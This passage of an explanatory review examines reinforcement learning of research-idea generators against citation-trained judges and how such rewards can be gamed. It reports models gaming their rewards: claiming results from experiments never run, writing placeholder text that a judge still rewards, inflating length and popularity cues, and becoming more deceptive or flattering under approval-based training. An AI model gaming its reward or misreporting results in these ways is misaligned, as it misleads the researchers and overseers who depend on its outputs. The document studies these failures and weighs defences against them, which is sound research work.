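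The voting may be biased against Scientific Thinker, because one of the three voters in every contest was also the rival, and language models tend to favour text like their own. Even so, a 30-billion-parameter model went from losing about two in three contests against GPT-5.2 to winning three in five.

These contests also provide a check on the head-to-head result. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 37.5 to 61.0 percent against GPT-5.2 implies that the trained policy would beat the untrained one 72 percent of the time. The six comparisons in the table imply between 72 and 79 percent, while the trained policy won 81.5 and 83.0 percent in the direct contests. The policy therefore improved against very different opponents, but the direct contests somewhat overstate the improvement.

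### What the voters know

The voters received the same prompt as the reward model, so they too predicted which idea would have more citations. The evaluation therefore measures how well the policy meets the criterion it was trained on. Using three other models guards against the possibility that the policy learned to exploit peculiarities of one small judge, but not against mistakes that all language models share.

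As evidence that the voters are reliable, Tong and colleagues report that the majority picks the more cited paper 84.4 percent of the time on the main citation test. But that test uses published papers, some of them famous, with wide citation gaps. Two ideas that versions of the same model wrote for the same seed have no citation history for the voters to draw on, and they are probably much closer in merit.

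If the voters were less accurate on invented ideas than on real papers, the trained policy's 83 percent win rate would be hard to explain. The win rate could not exceed the voters' accuracy if their mistakes fell equally on both policies. Voters who were right 75 percent of the time would pick a policy that always had the better idea in only 75 percent of contests. With voters who are right 84.4 percent of the time, the trained policy would need the better idea for 98 percent of the seeds to win 83 percent of the contests. So either the voters are at least as accurate on invented ideas as on real papers or, as seems more likely, their mistakes favour the trained policy.

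*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of AI-generated research ideas with what researchers later published. A Llama model wrote 200 ideas, half with the help of a search through papers from before June 2023. Jiang then looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months, and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its most successful match. An idea with no match scored zero. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas.

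Among the 100 ideas that drew on the search, ratings for expected impact and novelty correlated negatively with scores (−0.23 and −0.29), while ratings for feasibility correlated positively (0.25). Among the other 100 ideas, no rating correlated significantly with the score.

This is weak evidence about Tong and colleagues' voters. Jiang used one judge, which marked each idea separately and had not been trained on citations. His score favours conventional ideas, because an original one may match nothing. The Llama model's training data also ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was meant to predict. Still, as follow-ups to the 2025 seed papers accumulate, Tong and colleagues could use his approach to test the voters directly, by checking whether the winning ideas resemble the more successful follow-ups.

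### Results without experiments

Given a seed paper on financial reasoning, Scientific Thinker generated an abstract for MarketFlow, a system that keeps learning from live market data. According to the abstract, MarketFlow makes fewer reasoning errors than existing models on a new benchmark, although neither the system nor the benchmark exists.

The untrained policy's abstracts report imaginary results too, and the prompt encourages this by asking for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. This is a problem because the judge was trained on real abstracts, in which a reported strong result is usually evidence that somebody obtained it, and strong results attract citations. The policy can claim such a result without running any experiment. The judge might therefore prefer an abstract that claims success to one that accurately describes an experiment still to be done.

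Some of the invented findings don't even fit the proposal. In the earlier example, the problem raised in the seed paper is that training narrows the range of solutions a model explores. In Scientific Thinker's abstract, the new bonus makes the model's final answers less varied than standard training does, yet makes its correct solutions more diverse. Both could be true if the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, but a supervisor would want an explanation. The published summaries of the voters' reasons don't mention this apparent conflict.

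Gu and colleagues note that one way a policy can earn a high reward is by claiming, without support, that experiments have been completed. Their system subtracts points when an idea presents expected outcomes as established results, and another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it. When they removed the quality checks, the policy lost 69 of 76 contests against the full system. The checks also covered novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, so it's unclear how much invented results contributed to the losses.

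Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models and that, without experiments, it may not reflect the ideas' potential impact. They propose carrying out some of the ideas, and they want future work to better recognise distinctive and diverse ones. The current reward doesn't encourage variety, because each idea only has to beat the other seven for the same seed, so the same kind of proposal could win for thousands of seeds.

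### Ideas for a stated goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) also train an idea generator on citations, and they criticise Tong and colleagues' design. They object that a choice between two papers discards most of the information in the citation counts, since the judge learns no more from 500 citations against 10 than from 20 against 10. They also object that the two papers usually pursue different aims, so the judge can succeed by noticing a popular topic or an impressive result without learning which idea would best serve a particular aim.

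Their alternative scores each idea together with a research goal. They sampled 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, and a language model extracted from each a goal of about 100 words and an idea of about 200. Its instructions were to leave out results, comparisons with earlier work and claims of superiority. They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five bands:

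| Band | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

A ten-year-old paper with 120 citations averages 12 a year, which puts it in the medium band. The reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, takes a goal and an idea as input and predicts the idea's citation band. The generator first learns to reproduce the real ideas for a set of goals. It then generates four ideas for each goal, and GRPO compares their rewards.

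This fixes two problems with the win-rate reward. The average reward can now rise, so it shows whether the policy's ideas are scoring better with the reward model. And when all four ideas fall in the same band, none gets a positive advantage, so training no longer reinforces the best of four weak ideas. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing from such groups, and there may be many of them because only five rewards are possible.

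Kale and colleagues trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the generator on the other, to make it harder for the generator to benefit from papers the reward model had memorised. Tong and colleagues had a similar safeguard because their judge trained on papers up to 2024 and their seeds are from 2025. Neither safeguard stops the generator from exploiting general errors in the reward.

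### How much depends on the goal

The reward model predicted the correct band for 48.0 percent of test papers, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. Always guessing the most common band would give about 21 percent. Exact accuracy partly depends on knowing where the bands begin, so rank correlation is a fairer comparison. The reward model's rank correlation was 0.76, and GPT-5's was 0.40. The test papers come from the same years as the training papers, so the underlying Qwen3 model may have read about some of them. Tong and colleagues tested on papers from 2025 to address this problem.

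A more serious question is what these predictions are based on. Kale and colleagues also trained simple classifiers based only on which words occur in the text. One reached 34.5 percent accuracy from the goal alone, 35.6 percent from the idea alone, and 36.2 percent from both. For this classifier, the goal alone predicts citations almost as well as the goal and the idea together.

That matters because the generator is given its goal. Any part of the reward that depends only on the goal is the same for all four ideas, and GRPO subtracts it. The policy learns from differences between ideas for one goal, and the 48.0 percent is weak evidence of how well the reward model detects those differences. The reward model wasn't trained on them either, because each paper in the training data supplies its own goal and a single idea. Kale and colleagues criticize Tong and colleagues for never comparing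 ideas for the same goal, but their own reward model has the same problem. They could test it by collecting groups of papers with nearly identical goals and checking whether it ranks the ideas within each group correctly.

### Three evaluators, three answers

For the evaluation, the generator wrote ideas for 7,472 goals from papers it had not trained on. Three OpenAI models compared each idea with the real paper's idea and decided whether it was at least comparable in expected scientific contribution, with instructions to answer no in borderline cases. Kale and colleagues call the percentage of positive answers the impact rate:

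| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitating real ideas | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66 | 27.30 | 50.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60 | 59.53 | 81.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 19.90 |
| Majority | 30.66 | 26.61 | 51.66 |

All three evaluators rate the ideas from reinforcement learning higher, and with so many goals the difference can't be luck. But the share of these ideas that match or beat real research is nearly meaningless, because it ranges from 20 percent with GPT-5.1 as the evaluator to 82 percent with GPT-4.1. The majority figure of 51.66 percent mostly reproduces the result from GPT-4o, which falls between the other two. Tong and colleagues checked their evaluators against real citation counts, but Kale and colleagues report no such check.

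The evaluators also saw the real idea's citation band and were instructed to apply a higher standard when it was high, so the comparison is less independent of citations than it could be. Kale and colleagues report a second score that weights each success by the real idea's band, from 1 for the lowest to 5 for the highest. These scores can't be right as printed, because with 3,860 successes and the published number of papers in each band, the average must be at least about 0.93, but the reported figure is 0.76. The impact rates don't depend on this calculation.

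Removing results from the training data did not keep them out of the generated ideas. The generator's prompt forbids performance claims and the phrase "state-of-the-art", but one of the showcased ideas, a system called MAViT for detecting fake faces, includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. The reward model had few such claims to learn from, since the extraction was meant to remove them, so its scores for ideas that contain them are unpredictable. Kale and colleagues have no separate penalty like the one in *TIGER*.

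The paper lists several limitations. Citations reflect visibility and the habits of a field, automatic extraction can lose detail, language models may be biased evaluators, and the data cover only computer science and related work. The paper also warns that people could use such systems to chase citations, and it does not present the method as a substitute for scientific judgement.

Fixing the goal prevents the policy from winning by switching to a more popular problem. But someone else must then choose the goal, which is a large part of taste. The supervisor's two proposals have different goals, and her difficulty is choosing between them. Some of the extracted goals even contain part of the solution. One names self-supervised learning as the method for improving image classification from few examples.

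Kale and colleagues' labels control for topic less well than Tong and colleagues' labels do. Tong and colleagues at least compare papers from the same subcategory, whereas Kale and colleagues adjust only for age. A paper in a small branch of logic could be the most cited in its field with four citations a year and still be placed in the low band, while a routine paper on chatbots with twenty a year is placed in the high band. Giving all four ideas the same goal removes much of the advantage of popular topics during training, but a policy asked to detect cracks in road surfaces can still propose doing it with a chatbot.

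## Reward hacking by popularity

A policy may earn a high reward by proposing a chatbot for finding cracks in road surfaces, even if a chatbot isn't the best way to find them. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this. If chatbot papers really attract more citations, a judge that predicted citations perfectly would still score the chatbot higher.

### A toy model

Suppose that a paper's reception is the sum of two independent quantities:

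reception = quality + popularity

Suppose quality and popularity each follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for popularity. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. A judge that knows every paper's reception exactly, and always picks the better received of two random papers, would pick the one with the higher quality only 65 percent of the time.

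Now a policy writes 100 ideas and the judge picks the best. On average, the winner's reception is 5.6 points above the mean. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance in reception, so it gets one fifth of the gain:

| Best of 100, chosen by | Gain in quality | Gain in popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Quality | 2.5 | 0 |

The judge is still worth using here because the winner is clearly better than an average idea, and choosing from 10,000 ideas instead of 100 would raise the gain in quality to 1.7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that when a reward equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of reward brings the same fraction of a point of true value. Harder selection would therefore always help if nothing else went wrong.

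But selection takes ideas as they come, while training lets the policy change them. Suppose the policy learns to make any idea more popular, and each point of popularity it adds costs 0.1 points of quality, perhaps because a fashionable method replaces a more suitable one. Starting from the best of 100:

| Popularity added | Quality | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 10.1 |
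| 11 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| 20 | −0.9 | 23.6 |

The reward quadruples while quality falls below that of an average idea. The judge's scores are accurate, since in this model the community would receive the final idea very well.

Scientific Thinker's win-rate reward puts some limit on simple tricks. Once all eight ideas in a group have a catchy name, the name gives none of them an advantage, so training stops reinforcing it. Training doesn't remove the name either, because an idea without one would now lose. The limit doesn't apply to a cue that comes in degrees, such as the size of a claimed improvement, because an idea can still win by claiming more than the others.

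A policy can exploit a popularity-based reward by learning cues that attract citations or by finding text that the judge overrates. People and models can also change the citation record.

### Cues that do attract citations

Tong and colleagues published three pairs of ideas from before and after training, with summaries of the voters' reasons. In one pair, Scientific Thinker's idea is the exploration bonus, which it named UG-VR. One of Gemini 3 Pro's reasons for preferring it is that it is "better-branded" than the untrained policy's idea, which has the less memorable name "distributional priming".

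In another pair, the untrained policy proposed a system that detects when a financial document lacks a figure and asks for it, while Scientific Thinker proposed MarketFlow, a system for learning from live market data. A bank might find the first system at least as useful, but all three voters preferred MarketFlow and cited its topicality as a reason. Gemini 3 Pro's summary mentions "trending" methods, GLM-5's mentions current research trends, and GPT-5.2's mentions a problem of high current interest. In the remaining pair, about software agents that learn to use new tools, the voters cited breadth and reusability and did not mention branding or fashion.

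Branding or fashion appears in four of the nine reasons. Tong and colleagues chose these few cases to illustrate their method, so they show that popularity cues can help an idea win but not how often this happens. They also don't show that training taught the policy to use such cues, since the untrained policy gave two of its three systems catchy acronyms too. Tong and colleagues could estimate how often each policy uses these cues by counting coined names and fashionable methods in the ideas they already have for all 400 test papers.

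Some cues should be rewarded. All three voters preferred UG-VR partly because other researchers could easily build on it, which a supervisor would also count in its favour. Fashion is harder to assess. A topic may be fashionable because many competent people have concluded that it matters, in which case following the trend is reasonable. But a crowded topic leaves less for each new project to discover, and citation counts don't reflect that.

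*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward based entirely on surface features, such as citations and legal jargon, and tracked a separate measure of true reward. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the surface reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. In the second half of training it averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03. The model kept adding the rewarded features until it reached the limit on answer length. This is an extreme case, in which the policy learns only the style of good work. A judge trained on citation counts is a better target, because they reflect quality to some extent.

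### Approval as the reward

Developers have also trained models directly on the approval of an audience. In *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best*, Kyle Corbitt, the founder of the training company OpenPipe, describes a reward model he trained on 114,000 stories from Hacker News, a forum where technology enthusiasts vote on links. The model predicts a story's upvotes from its title, URL, date and content. According to Web Directions' *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, a summary of an interview with Corbitt, a model that wrote Hacker News titles learned to produce clickbait for every story. Corbitt generally advises having a language model grade answers against written criteria, and revising the criteria whenever the model being trained learns to exploit them.

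El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured how training for approval affects honesty. They trained two 8-billion-parameter open models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose one. The model then trained on the winning message and, in one version, also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content.

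The table shows results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50, in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages with misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
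| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Disinformation rose most, nearly tripling, in the case where approval rose most. But most messages still contained none, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

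The abstract makes the trade-off look simpler than it is. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches also became less accurate but gained almost no approval, so some of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself. Training on messages picked at random would show how much.

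The gain in approval extended from the simulated audience to real people. When El and Zou asked participants which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of release because the model had become excessively flattering. The company believed that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

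Researchers who cite papers are a more demanding audience than shoppers or chatbot users, since they can lose months by building on a false result. This protects the citation record to some extent, but not the training of an idea generator, whose ideas are rewarded before any researcher tries to build on them.

### Text that the judge overrates

A reward model can also be wrong, especially about text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the raters saw, at lengths where longer is no longer better.

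Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, encountered several such errors while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. The model reads a research question taken from a published paper and proposes a method. The reward comes from a judge model rather than from citations. The judge compares the proposal with the paper's abstract and gives a reward of 1 if the core method matches and 0 if it doesn't.

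The policy's more ordinary tricks were writing very long proposals, vague ones that could match almost anything, or very specific ones that had nothing to do with the question. It also learned a much stranger trick, which was to write a placeholder, something like "your answer here", instead of an idea. The judge could see both the question and the real abstract, so in its reasoning it filled in the missing idea, found that this idea matched the abstract, and awarded a 1.

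The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1 by the eleventh. The rise came from reward hacking, although on a graph it looks as if the model suddenly learned to do research. Salimi and colleagues discovered the hacking by reading proposals that had received the full reward, and they changed the judge to stop it.

They went on to test more than 50 prompts for the judge, along with several other designs. As a benchmark they used 177 proposals from various training runs, including some that had fooled earlier judges, and seven experts decided which ones really matched. Precision is the share of rewarded proposals that deserved the reward, and recall is the share of deserving proposals that received it:

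| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap of key terms | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| One model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Simulated conference review | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

In the final design, two copies of a model act as analysts. They break the proposal and the abstract down into their methods, compare those methods, and respond to each other's arguments. A third copy reads the debate and gives the verdict. Salimi and colleagues accept the low recall because missing a good idea only slows training, while rewarding a bad one trains the policy to repeat it.

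That reasoning is sound, but the perfect precision is based on few cases. The judge's published accuracy of 78 percent implies that it rewarded only about 17 of the 177 proposals in each run. Even with no mistakes in 17, the true share of undeserved rewards could be as high as one in six. Salimi and colleagues also chose the design using these same 177 proposals, and reinforcement learning will keep searching for tricks that appear in none of them.

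Another drawback of the debating judge is that it rewards only ideas that resemble the published answer, so a better but different idea earns no reward. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour proposals that resemble well-known literature.

Scientific Judge is safe from the exact placeholder trick because it has no target abstract to copy from. A vague proposal could still do well if the judge fills in a sensible way to carry it out. The judge is more obviously vulnerable to invented results, like those in the MarketFlow abstract.

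### How far training can go

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of this effect. Asking people to rate enough replies would have been too expensive, so they replaced human raters with a large reward model, the "gold model", which labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and then scored the policies' replies with the gold model.

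The score from the smaller model, the proxy, kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and log is the natural logarithm. The constant a reflects how much good the early training does, and b how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

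| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (the peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

Training beyond the peak is called overoptimisation. At a divergence of 148, all the benefit has gone, but the proxy score is higher than ever.

Gao and colleagues found a similar curve, d × (a − b × d), for picking the best of n replies. They fitted it to results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

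These experiments are from 2022 and used small models, some with only 3 million parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the subject with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

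M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence the designers allow, σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible replies, and p is the share of those replies relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't make full use of the data. If K is much larger than the other term, extra drift brings no gain and risks overoptimisation.

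Because of the logarithm, more data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, the limit is 4.9σ for the 75,530 computer science pairs in Tong and colleagues' dataset and 5.3σ for all 720,341 pairs, an increase of 9 percent from nearly ten times as much data.

The experiments agree with the theory fairly well. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 replies. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted just as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when they added enough random noise to change a third of the labels, which is reassuring for a citation dataset, where luck decides some of the comparisons.

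However, the theory is little help in deciding how far Scientific Thinker can safely drift. It assumes that the comparisons involve the kind of replies the policy will write, and that there is no evidence that a reply nobody has compared is better than average. None of Tong and colleagues' 720,341 comparisons involves a model-written idea. Some of what Scientific Judge learned from papers presumably applies to ideas, but nobody knows how much. A few thousand comparisons between generated ideas might help more than another million pairs of papers.

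Both studies also measure only the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments don't capture a second gap, between the labels and what people really want. This limitation matters more for citations than for most rewards. For RLCF, more citation data brings Scientific Judge closer to citation counts without making those counts a better measure of good research.

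### Changing the citation record

So far, the citation record has stayed fixed while the policy learned to exploit it. If models trained on citations come to influence careers or funding, people will have a stronger motive to change the record.

Citation trading predates language models. Clarivate, which publishes journal impact factors, withholds them from journals whose citation patterns look manipulated. Tong and colleagues' pairing rule offers only modest protection, because it requires a gap of just eight citations between two papers from the same field. If ten authors agree to cite each other's papers once, each paper gains nine citations, which is enough to beat an uncited paper. Forum votes are even easier to manipulate when a dataset has no minimum gap. The StackExchange pairs that Wang, Lin and colleagues used for *WorldPM* have none, so two friends with an account each can reverse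 a narrow result.

Models that write papers could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Scientific Thinker proposes follow-ups to highly cited papers, and a follow-up normally cites the work it builds on. If a laboratory automatically turned 30 such ideas into papers, the original could gain 30 citations without anyone reading it. The next judge would then learn from citation data in which already famous papers had an even larger lead. Tong and colleagues warn that people could misuse idea generators to produce poor ideas in bulk or to assist academic misconduct, and they recommend human oversight.

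A prediction can also make itself come true, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a subject, two equally good papers appear, and anyone who sees either paper has a 4 percent chance of citing it. A reading app ranks new work with the judge, so half of the researchers see the paper the judge ranks higher and a quarter see the other. The papers end up with 20 and 10 citations. The pair qualifies as training data, and the judge's choice counts as correct, even though its ranking caused the difference. The judge's measured accuracy would rise as more people used the app.

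Authors could also tailor their abstracts to the judge. OpenMOSS has released it, so anyone can generate 100 versions of an abstract and keep the one it ranks highest. If readers or funders relied on the judge, authors would benefit from doing this, and features that once distinguished good abstracts would soon appear in all abstracts.

None of this can have affected the existing judge much, because its training papers date from 2024 or earlier, and Tong and colleagues collected them and their citation counts before publishing the method. It would matter for a successor trained on citations from 2027 or 2028. The developers of a reading app could check for self-fulfilling predictions by ranking a random sample of papers without the judge and measuring the judge's accuracy only on that sample.

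### Defences

Each of the usual defences helps with some of these problems and leaves others untouched:

| Defence | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty | Strange text far from the starting model's output | Fashionable ideas that the starting model already produces |
| Several judges | Errors peculiar to one judge | Anything that all the judges learned from citations |
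| Refreshed labels | New tricks that the judge hasn't met | The preferences of whoever supplies the labels |
| Hiding brands and results | Famous names and invented findings | Fashionable topics and methods |
| Comparing ideas for the same goal | Switching to a more popular problem | Fashionable methods, and the choice of goal |
| Human audit | Tricks that a reader can recognise | Ideas that look good but aren't |

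The drift penalty protects less than its wide use suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty stopped the policy earlier but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.Selecting for popularity also requires little drift. Choosing the best of 100 ideas produces a KL divergence of only about 3.6, and in the toy model four fifths of the resulting gain is popularity. Salimi and colleagues set the penalty to zero and relied on their judge instead.

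With several judges, developers can average the scores or use the lowest one, so that the policy has to satisfy all of them. Averaging the scores of four judges halves the typical error if their errors are independent. But if all four learned from citations, they share the same bias toward popularity, and averaging doesn't reduce it. Even for ordinary errors, the protection is partial. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

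Refreshing the labels means periodically pausing training to collect new comparisons of the policy's current output and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, in which case dividing the training into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold score. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the gold score at d = 4.5 from 1.79 to about 4.3, and the peak would move further out. These assumptions are optimistic, however, and citations are an especially poor source of fresh labels, because somebody would have to carry out the ideas, publish them and wait for years. In practice, the new labels would have to come from specialists, who could also judge quality directly.

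Hiding brands and results takes little work, and for a proposal it loses nothing, since any results are imaginary. In *TIGER*, Gu and colleagues already rewrite ideas in neutral language before scoring them. Scientific Judge would probably need retraining on papers edited in the same way, because the edited ideas would otherwise be unlike its training data. Comparing ideas that share a goal, as Kale and colleagues do, also takes little work once somebody has chosen the goals.

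Reading the output is the defence with the best record, since it is how Salimi and colleagues caught the placeholders. It needn't take long. If a trick appears in one idea out of a hundred, a person who reads 300 random ideas has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Reading the ideas with the highest rewards should find it sooner. But reading works best against absurd output. A reader who likes the current fashion will mistake a fashionable idea with a good name for a good idea.

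No published experiment appears to have used an independent standard to measure overoptimisation of a judge trained on citations. Tong and colleagues' voters answered the same question about citations as the reward model, so their votes weren't an independent standard. Salimi and colleagues asked experts to rate ideas for 30 open research questions. Their trained model scored higher than its starting model for novelty (3.43 against 2.83 out of 5) and effectiveness (3.38 against 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility. However, their reward didn't come from citations, and the trained model chose its best idea out of ten. The experts also rated no versions from partway through training, so we can't tell from the ratings whether one of those was better than the finished model.

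The missing test for overoptimisation is affordable. Researchers could train Scientific Thinker for much longer than Tong and colleagues did, save five copies along the way, and have each copy write ideas for the same 200 seed papers. Specialists would compare these ideas with the untrained policy's, with names and results removed, and Scientific Judge would compare the same pairs. This would take 1,000 expert comparisons, and each copy's win rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If training overoptimised the policy, its win rate would keep rising with the judge but start to fall with the specialists.

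## Whose preferences the model learns

The specialists in such a test would often disagree, as would the supervisor's colleagues if she showed them her two proposals. When members disagree, "the community prefers A" could mean that most of them prefer A, that A would benefit them more in total, or that people on every side can accept A. Any training method implements one of these meanings, or something in between, though often its designers didn't choose it.

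### Pooled comparisons

A typical preference dataset records which item won each comparison but not who chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context. They imagine a company that trains a college-advice chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss advice they need to afford college.

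The same thing can happen with research. Suppose 100 researchers compare two projects, and we could somehow measure how much each project is worth to them:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 researchers | 6 | 5 | A |
| 20 researchers | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.0 | 80% choose A |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices scores A 1.39 higher than B, although B is worth more on average. The choices would be the same even if B were worth 1,000 to each of the twenty. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such choices can always rank items by their average value, however much data it has.

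They also prove what the Bradley-Terry model does instead. It ranks items by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule:

Borda(a) = the average, over the other items b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. To see how the rule works, suppose 60 researchers prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A:

| Item | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
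|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 |

B comes first, although 60 of the 100 prefer A. That may be a sensible compromise, since B is nobody's last choice. But B wins only because C is included, and A would win if they were the only two options. The majority also has a reason to lie, because if the 60 claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who want to influence a model have this incentive. An author could similarly cite a weak alternative instead of her strongest rival.

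Pooling preferences does no harm when the disagreement is like random noise that affects every item equally, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. It becomes a problem when a group of people consistently wants something different from the rest.

Scientific Judge can favour majorities more strongly than the Borda count does. It does best in training by always picking the more likely winner, so if papers like A beat papers like B 60 percent of the time, it should pick A every time. In a tournament between the three items above, it would give A two wins out of two and B one. Scientific Thinker would then learn to propose ideas like A, which lost the Borda count.

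### How many votes a field has

A citation count weights every reference equally, so a group's influence depends on how many papers it publishes and how many references each paper contains. Suppose two schools of thought share an arXiv subcategory. One publishes 2,000 papers a year with 40 references each, and the other publishes 200 with 25 each. The first school produces 80,000 references a year and the second 5,000, so the first accounts for 94 percent of the total.

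An established research programme has the same advantage over a new one, because five people working on a new approach can't give each other many citations. Work in languages other than English probably has fewer recorded citations, both because fewer researchers can read it and because citation databases may miss the journals that cite it. These effects follow from how citation counts arise, but their size in Tong and colleagues' data is uncertain.

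Matching by subcategory removes the imbalance between fields such as mathematics and physics, but within a subcategory the larger school keeps its advantage.

Matching also applies only to the training pairs. Scientific Thinker's eight ideas for a seed paper can come from different fields, and the judge then has to compare ideas across fields, which it wasn't trained to do. The natural prediction is that the idea from the larger field will get more citations.

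Instead of counting citations, a developer could measure the share of each school of thought that cites a paper. But someone would have to decide how to divide researchers into schools, and whether a school with five members should count as much as one with 2,000.

### One researcher's taste

A model could instead learn what one person prefers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, separate the description of a proposal from the value that a researcher places on it. A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone, but each researcher has her own weights:

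preference for A over B = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) + adjustments

Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, B scores the reverse, and they tie on everything else. For a researcher who puts a weight of 0.5 on novelty and 0.2 on generality, the weighted difference is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so she prefers A. Her colleague agrees with her on every score but has the two weights swapped, so his difference is −0.6 and he prefers B. The adjustments come from rules for tastes that fixed weights can't express, such as caring about generality only in theoretical work.

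Fifteen comparisons are too few to learn all this from scratch, so Fan and colleagues begin with a population model, meant to represent the preferences of researchers in general. They improve it with later evidence, such as the finished paper, follow-up work and citations. A "teacher" model uses this evidence to find mistakes in the judgements of a "student" model, which receives only the proposals, and rewrites the student's instructions. For example, the student kept treating new arrangements of known methods as fundamentally new, so the teacher added an instruction to reserve the top novelty score for new building blocks. An automatic check rejects any instruction that reveals how a particular proposal turned out.

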